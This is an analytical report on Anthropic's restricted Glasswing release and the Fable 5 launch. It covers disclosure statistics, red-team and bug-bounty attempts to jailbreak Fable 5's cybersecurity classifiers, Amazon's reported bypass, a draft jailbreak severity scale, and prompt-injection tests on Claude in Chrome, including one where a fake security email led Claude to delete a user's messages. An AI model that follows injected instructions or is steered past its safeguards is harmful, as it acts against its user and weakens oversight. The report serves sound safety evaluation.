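Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the open-source flaws, whatever their severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, records its counts for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

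| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws, more than ten weeks after the last of their 90-day periods ended. So the May count was low partly because it was taken early, but that probably explains less than Anthropic hoped.

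The outside firms could not keep up either. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates by 26 August. By 2 November they had reviewed 1,368 more, while Claude models had found almost 12,000 new ones. Maintainers added 208 patches in the same period. At that rate they would take about four years to clear the outstanding reports, even if no new ones arrived.

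The queue is probably less alarming than its length suggests. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. About 3,200 of the reports also went out without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. The patch count also leaves out some fixes that maintainers made quietly.

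There is no count for the last step, installation. Anthropic's patch figure covers fixes that maintainers have published, but these don't protect a hospital that never updates its servers.

### The dispute over the numbers

The security company VulnCheck, where Garrity works, has been Glasswing's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Those numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, a record separate from the dashboard, in which the company commits to the details of each flaw before revealing them. The dashboard showed 421 patches in late August and 629 in November, so fixes were arriving much faster than VulnCheck suggested. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and reasonably took it as a sign of careless record-keeping.

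VulnCheck also pointed to more than 1,600 ledger entries marked as duplicates, and took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic had not yet disclosed them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the entries are little evidence that anyone else found the same flaws.

The underlying worry was still right, because criminals can find the same flaws as Anthropic, just as other defenders have. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security startup Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

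In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that different people are finding the same flaws more often, and that a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for months. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it will cut the secrecy period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It will also publish serious flaws that are already overdue, after giving the software's maintainers another 30 days.

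Under the new rule, the flaw reported on 7 April would have reached its deadline on 7 May, a month before Fable 5. But if the maintainer hasn't patched the flaw by then, publication alerts users and attackers on the same day. The change makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, and otherwise does harm. Anthropic has promised to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers, attach a patch where it can, and allow more time for flaws in systems such as critical infrastructure.

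Anthropic has also moved some of the checking to the maintainers. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's OSS Scanner sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in. This shortens the wait at Anthropic's end, but the early results from curl, the data transfer tool, were poor. Of the 34 published reports VulnCheck counted, curl's maintainers had rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine.

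All of this concerns only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data, points out that the dashboard never includes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. So outsiders can measure Glasswing's results in open-source software, where repair is slowest, but can see little of the vendors' own patching, where defenders probably did best.

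### How much the model added

Mozilla is a visible exception. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla can itself check a flaw in its code, write the patch, and send the new version to users, most of whose browsers update automatically. The useful time for these 271 flaws was therefore almost certainly positive.

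The comparison with version 148 is weaker evidence about the model, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The industry figures have the same problem. In its June review, Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 well-known organisations published. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also included up to $100 million in free usage, and a sharp rise in spending on older models might have produced much of the same increase.

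curl offers a harder test, since its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview reported five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities there, and only one was real, with low severity. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. One very well-audited project can't settle the matter, but the result does suggest that older models could already find much of what there was to find.

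Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered. This may be more useful than finding flaws nobody else could when checking is the bottleneck. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, similarly said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model scanned code much faster and helped experienced staff cut false positives. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still had to direct the model and validate its results.

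The gain in writing exploits was clearer. Epoch AI combined the cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal, partly because they relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

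### How long the lead lasted

A seven-month lead over the trend would have given defenders until about early November. How long they actually had depends on what counts as attackers having a similar ability.

| Date in 2026 | What had become available | Who could use its hacking skills | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, about as strong in outside tests cited by Axios | Defenders whom OpenAI had vetted | 37 |
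| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Nobody, unless the safeguards failed | 63 |
| By 6 September | GLM-5.3, with public weights | Anyone with enough computing power | 152 at most |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with public weights | Anyone with enough computing power | 211 |

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview kept some advantage because it also completed a harder range, which no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

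GLM-5.3 is a better candidate for the end of defenders' head start than OpenAI's model, because OpenAI restricted its model too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and at first limited it to trusted partners. Z.ai published the weights within about three weeks.

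In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models like Mythos Preview are now available to attackers. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in describing a free rival as dangerous, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56.

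Defenders' lead over attackers lasted about five months from the announcement, though many partners had started several weeks earlier. In June Anthropic forecast that rival models without safeguards might appear within 6 to 12 months, but the first appeared in about three.

Five months was plenty of time to fix a flaw in Firefox. But by November, two months after the extra time had run out, nobody had reported a flaw in open-source software that a firm had already confirmed.

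Another Chinese company, Moonshot, took more care with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%. When a model's weights are public, leaving such material out is a more robust precaution than training the model to refuse. But leaving it out removed less than a fifth of the gain over the previous model, and Moonshot published the weights twelve days after the release.

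More capable models had come out by then. As Quinn noted, in April the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. It then built harder cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

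The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra help. The result therefore measures the models' ability and is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version. But an organisation that spent the summer fixing everything Mythos Preview could find now has to consider what Astra could find, and it has to fix those weaknesses before somebody publishes the weights of an equally strong model. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

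### The rise in attacks

AI-assisted attacks rose sharply that autumn. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

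There is little evidence that the arrival of GLM-5.3 ended the defenders' head start and led to the attacks, although the dates fit closely. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. However, attribution is difficult because an attacker can run an open model privately and leave no record with its developer.

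The attacks also seem to have been mostly of a kind that Glasswing could not have stopped. The British agency found them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Glasswing looks for unknown flaws, which doesn't help a company that reuses passwords or ignores last year's updates. The rise is therefore weak evidence that Glasswing failed, though it suggests that unknown flaws were a smaller part of the autumn's problem than the attention given to Mythos implied.

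VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws is just as hard to interpret. Of 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have used. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the count would also be low if the programme had worked and maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

Judging the policy would require knowing how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or had kept it entirely to itself. Nobody can observe either. The nearest substitute would be to compare how often attackers used previously unknown flaws to get into the software of organisations that Anthropic admitted in April and of those that had to wait until June. That comparison would be rough, because the April group was mostly technology companies with large security teams, while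 the June group included hospitals and water utilities.

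## Do safeguards prepared during a limited release hold at general release?

When Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June 2026, it relied on safeguards alone to keep the public from using the hacking skills that had led it to restrict Mythos Preview. Within three days, it was in a dispute with the US government over those safeguards.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model but lacks the cybersecurity restrictions.

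The cybersecurity check has two stages, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*. A probe looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and a second classifier makes the final decision on anything the probe flags. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, so a file or web page can trigger a block even if the user's question was harmless.

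Honest users lose less from a fallback than from a refusal because they still get an answer, but an attacker may get one too. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, so the design is only as safe as offering Opus 4.8 to the public.

The notice also helps attackers. When Anthropic stopped hiding its safeguard against building rival frontier models, its developer team explained in a message quoted by Willison that visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them. The same applies to the three classifiers, since an attacker who sees the switch to Opus 4.8 knows that an attempt has failed and can try different wording.

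Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, but this figure depends heavily on what people use Claude for. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. The figure could still be high because few sessions involve biology, although a working biologist might have met a fallback in nearly every session.

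The figure doesn't measure the classifiers' mistakes in either direction. The remaining sessions could have come from attackers or from students, and the 95% would include any session in which someone got past the classifiers.

Fallbacks mattered more in independent tests with many questions on the blocked subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Such a large drop suggests that the testers counted blocked questions as wrong, since Opus 4.8 could presumably have answered many of them. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

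### Attempts to break the safeguards before launch

Anthropic and several outside groups attacked the cybersecurity safeguards before the release. Some of them used bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. The results below come from SC Media's account of the model's system card.

| Tester | What the tester tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Offensive tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Blocked every task |
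| Anthropic | An automated attacker with 400 turns, which could go back and retry after a block | 5.4% success, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8 |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that worked on simpler individual tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours of trying to create ransomware | No success |
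| Trajectory Labs | Five days of work with custom software | An exploit for one Firefox flaw, against an earlier version of the safeguards |
| Unnamed partner | Single harmful requests, including with 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days of testing | A jailbreak for single requests, then for some multi-step actions, but no complete long attack |

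10a Labs and Trajectory Labs tested Fable's safeguards on Opus 4.8 rather than on Fable 5. This was a reasonable way to test whether the classifiers would catch an attack, but a poor way to judge what an attacker who got past them could do with the stronger model.

Attempts in the public bounty averaged 36 seconds, so many were probably quick guesses or automated variations. This makes the bounty less impressive than its size suggests. Within a few hours, the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions about discovering and exploiting flaws. It warned that its results were provisional and that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Even so, its progress suggests that an attacker's skill matters more than total hours spent.

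Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had earlier risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Two days without a universal jailbreak for long tasks would fit that trend, though the institute cautioned against comparing Fable 5 directly with other models.

Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that its staff could detect them before anyone used them at scale. Etay Maor, a threat researcher at Cato Networks, called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" because the dangerous ability is still in the model.

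The safeguards were strong partly because they blocked so much. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post that touched on security. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the classifiers.

### Three days of general release, then a suspension

Amazon, a Glasswing partner, tested Fable 5 soon after the launch. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported the findings to Anthropic.

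On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

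Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it received a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. Another source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

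At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both models under export controls. The company now needed government approval before any foreign national could use them, even inside the United States. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

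The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Lutnick wrote to the company that their negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and to the cloud platforms soon after.

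The version with fewer restrictions on hacking came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted Anthropic's checks on a few known organisations more than they trusted its classifiers.

### The dispute over severity

The administration argued that Anthropic had not taken a warning seriously. The White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but was "overly confident".

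Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

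Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and argued that withdrawing models over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the evidence.

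Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

The company placed the bypass in its "safety margin", which covers requests its classifiers block as a precaution even though they are probably harmless. In early July Anthropic published the four categories it uses to decide what Fable 5 should block.

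| Category | Examples | Intended response from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Block a large share, as a safety margin |
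| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow, with some false alarms |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the low-risk category. The demonstration code fits less clearly, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and makes no exception for exploits that weaker models can write.

The evidence supports Anthropic's view of how much harm the bypass could do. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The bypass also gave little reason to suspend Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to find flaws and write exploits.

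The government had a better argument about what the bypass might lead to. Researchers had got past the classifiers within two days of the launch, and on 12 June nobody could rule out that a more determined group would reach the dangerous abilities in the same way. Other companies' models had the same weakness, but an official told Axios that the administration did not consider them national security threats because they were below Mythos's level. That distinction is reasonable, since a failed safeguard matters more on a more capable model. The argument would have justified an urgent investigation, and perhaps a short pause, more easily than a ban on all foreign users.

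Neither side had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. As Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explains, the draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
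- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A jailbreak that provides nothing beyond what existing tools already offer scores 0 overall, regardless of its other scores. Based on Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably score 0.

Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools is sensible but can become too lenient. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The same rule lowers the score of a Fable jailbreak whenever a rival releases a strong model with weak safeguards. Developers could then excuse their own failures by pointing to each other's models, while attackers as a group became more capable.

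### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5 came back with an extra classifier that Anthropic had trained in cooperation with the government. The classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users soon complained that the model had become worse, with tighter limits on coding and blocks on basic biology questions. Anthropic also invited researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a bug bounty service, and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

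It then spent several months reducing the false alarms.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the safeguards | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New classifier against the reported bypass | More false alarms in coding; no figure |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 can search source code for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer security interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |

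For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic could instead have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise classifier, which it estimated would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

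Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifiers block. The 60% figure is particularly hard to interpret because Anthropic also began allowing people to search for vulnerabilities, which eliminated some interventions whether or not the classifier had become better at recognising honest users. The comparison was also with Fable 5's previous safeguards, which presumably included the stricter July classifier.

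Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which is the same model, gives a better idea of how much the safeguards lower performance. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. That is a noticeable loss for customers who only want to write software, though Fable 5.1 still did better than Fable 5, which scored 42.0%.

Anthropic also made different claims about the strength of the two models' safeguards. It reported no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, after tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security startup Gray Swan, it reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest level on Anthropic's draft scale, so that claim would still be true if testers had found a serious jailbreak one level lower.

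The rules for Fable 5.2 are similar. Requests involving exploits or malicious software go to Opus 4.8, while those involving dual-use biology and some work on building frontier models go to Opus 5. The classifiers block attempts to extract the model's reasoning without sending them to another model. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for 5.2 on its help page, but warns people doing routine security work to "expect high fallback rates".

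Anthropic's billing rules also imply that its security classifiers still had higher false-positive rates than some of its others, even though they were the ones it had the most reason to prepare during the restricted release. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block before any answer appears. It chose those subjects because its false-positive rates were lowest there as of September, and it does not charge for blocked security requests.

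### What the restricted release could have taught

Glasswing's members could not have shown whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold, because they used Mythos Preview without those safeguards. They also had little reason to attack safeguards, since they already had access to the capabilities an attacker would want. Anthropic could learn from their work what the model could do, and therefore what its classifiers needed to block.

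Their requests would also have been good examples of honest security work, which a classifier needs in training to recognise such work later. SC Media's account mentions two other kinds of training material, examples of forbidden exchanges and attacks by Anthropic's automated testers, which teach a classifier to catch misuse. The complaints on launch day suggest that Anthropic either learned little from its partners about avoiding false alarms or, as it says, chose to accept many of them for extra safety.

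The restricted release probably helped mainly by giving Anthropic time. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. Its tests on Opus 4.8, which was already public, were also more relevant than anything Glasswing's members did with Mythos Preview, because the testers were trying to defeat Fable's classifiers.

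Amazon's discovery shows that a vetted partner will sometimes attack a model's safeguards if its version of the model includes them. Amazon had good reason to look because it was selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers. If it had found the bypass during a limited preview of Fable 5, Anthropic could have trained the extra classifier before the public launch. The training took less than three weeks in June, so a preview of about a month might have been enough. The five days of early access to GPT-6 Astra were too few for such a fix.

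Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models together with their safeguards. This should catch more faults before launch, but a few expert teams cannot match the variety of people who try to misuse a public model. Criminals who find a fault have no reason to report it, so after general release the developer depends on its own monitoring to discover such faults. Anthropic weakened that monitoring by granting exemptions from data retention.

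## What early use can and cannot predict about later use

A limited release is partly an experiment in which the developer watches a small group of users to predict what everyone else will do with the model and where it will fail. Even with a large group, these predictions can be wrong if the group's members differ from the public or the developer measures the wrong thing.

### How many sessions it takes to see a rare fault

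Suppose that a fault occurs in one session in a million, independently of what happens in other sessions. If p is the probability of the fault, one session passes without it with probability 1 − p, and n sessions all pass without it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in one session per million, there is about a 39% chance that it will occur at least once in a preview of 500,000 sessions. The preview would probably end without anyone seeing the fault, yet 100 million sessions after general release would produce it about 100 times. The developer would need about three million preview sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it.

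A fault that never appears in early use may still appear later. If it is absent from 500,000 sessions, the developer can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about six sessions per million.

These figures assume that preview sessions are a random sample of later ones, which is rarely true. Suppose the fault occurs in one of every 10,000 sessions about medicine and in no others, and 1% of the public's sessions are about medicine. The overall rate is still one in a million, but the chance of seeing the fault in a preview depends on how often the participants discuss medicine.

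| Share of preview sessions about medicine | Such sessions in a preview of 500,000 | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1%, the same as the public | 5,000 | 39% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 99% |

Project Glasswing, with its security teams, was presumably near the top row.

Sessions are rarely independent either. A bank that runs the same script 100,000 times tests little more than one kind of request. Someone also has to notice the fault and report it. If users report only one occurrence in ten, the 39% chance of detecting the fault falls to about 5%.

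*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to learn more from a small test. The developer estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, instead of just recording whether it did so once. It then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to estimate the risk across all the queries it expects after release, which may number in the billions. This helps when a test is small but not when its users are unrepresentative, because the method works only if the test queries resemble later ones. The paper suggests taking test queries from past usage or a small beta test.

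None of this arithmetic applies to deliberate misuse, because an attacker's requests are not random. The attacker keeps changing them until one succeeds, and may then tell others how to do it.

### Early access by lottery

The most reliable way to measure the effects of early access is to assign it at random, so that people who get it are otherwise like those who don't. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues did this in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs.

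The experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024 at 66 large firms, when Microsoft let each firm buy at most 300 licences. Firms nominated workers who used these programs heavily, and a lottery gave half of the 7,137 participants optional access to Copilot. For six months, the researchers tracked both groups through Microsoft's usage records, which show when people open emails or join meetings but not what they write or say.

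In the table below, regular use means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Activity | Average before the experiment | Effect of getting a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 hours a week | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours a week | No significant change | No significant change |
| Time to finish a document with co-authors | 12 days | 1.7 days less | 3 days less |
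| Documents finished | 0.76 a week | No significant change | No significant change |

Workers in the Copilot experiment changed habits they could change alone, such as how they dealt with email. Shortening a meeting takes the agreement of everyone in it, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. The researchers looked for larger effects in teams with more licences and found no significant difference, but even in those teams only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. The experiment therefore can't show how meetings would change once a whole office has the tool.

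The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 41% of weeks, but the average was 6.3% at one firm and 75% at another. Differences between firms explained about 26% of the variation between workers, while differences between industries explained less than 5%. A developer that previewed a product at five firms could therefore get very different estimates of demand depending on which five it picked. It could also overestimate lasting demand from early use, since weekly use peaked at 55% when workers first got access and settled at around 37%.

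A lottery makes the comparison fair among the workers who enter it, but those workers may still differ from everyone else. Dillon and colleagues thought that firms might have entered especially keen workers. But *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56 firms, reports that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out because participants had only a 50% chance of a licence. Its estimate of the time regular users saved on email was only half an hour a week, partly because it counted only time spent reading.

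The experiment is good evidence about ordinary office work, but it could not have measured catastrophic misuse. If one user in 100,000 wanted to do serious harm, there would have been about a 3.5% chance that any of the roughly 3,570 workers with licences did. The real chance was probably lower, because employers had selected these workers. The researchers also could not have recognised misuse without seeing what people asked Copilot to do.

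### The Claude for Chrome pilot

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a version of Claude that could click buttons and fill in forms in the Chrome browser. The company wanted to learn about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that the AI follows them instead of the user's. In one test, an email made to look like it came from a security team got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking.

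*Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports that Anthropic tried 123 prompt-injection attacks before the pilot. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's new safeguards and 11.2% with them. These were laboratory results, so they explain why Anthropic kept the pilot small but don't show what happened to the people in it. The company acknowledged that internal testing could not reproduce all the ways people browse.

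Anthropic opened the tool to all Max subscribers in November and to subscribers on its other paid plans in December. It later removed the "beta" label and let Claude act without needing approval for each step. It also changed its tests during the rollout.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 prepared attacks | Pilot version, without new safeguards | 23.6% |
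| August 2025: 123 prepared attacks | Pilot version, with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025: automated attacker with 100 tries | Claude Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| 2026: stronger attacks from professional testers | Claude Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| 2026: stronger attacks from professional testers | Claude Fable 5, latest safeguards | 0.3% |

The two results for Opus 4.5 are the most informative. In November, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a rate about twelve times higher when Anthropic tried better attacks on the same model with safeguards from the same month. Part of the difference may come from changes in the model's settings and in how Anthropic graded the results. But the success rate depends on the attacks as well as the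 product, so a developer can't use a low rate in a preview to predict how the product will do once attackers improve.

A pilot also gives criminals little reason to attack, because someone who plants hidden instructions on a website gains almost nothing if only 1,000 people use a browser tool that might read them. Anthropic blocked financial sites and advised participants to avoid legal and medical ones, where an attack could do the most damage. These precautions were sensible, but they made the pilot less like later use.

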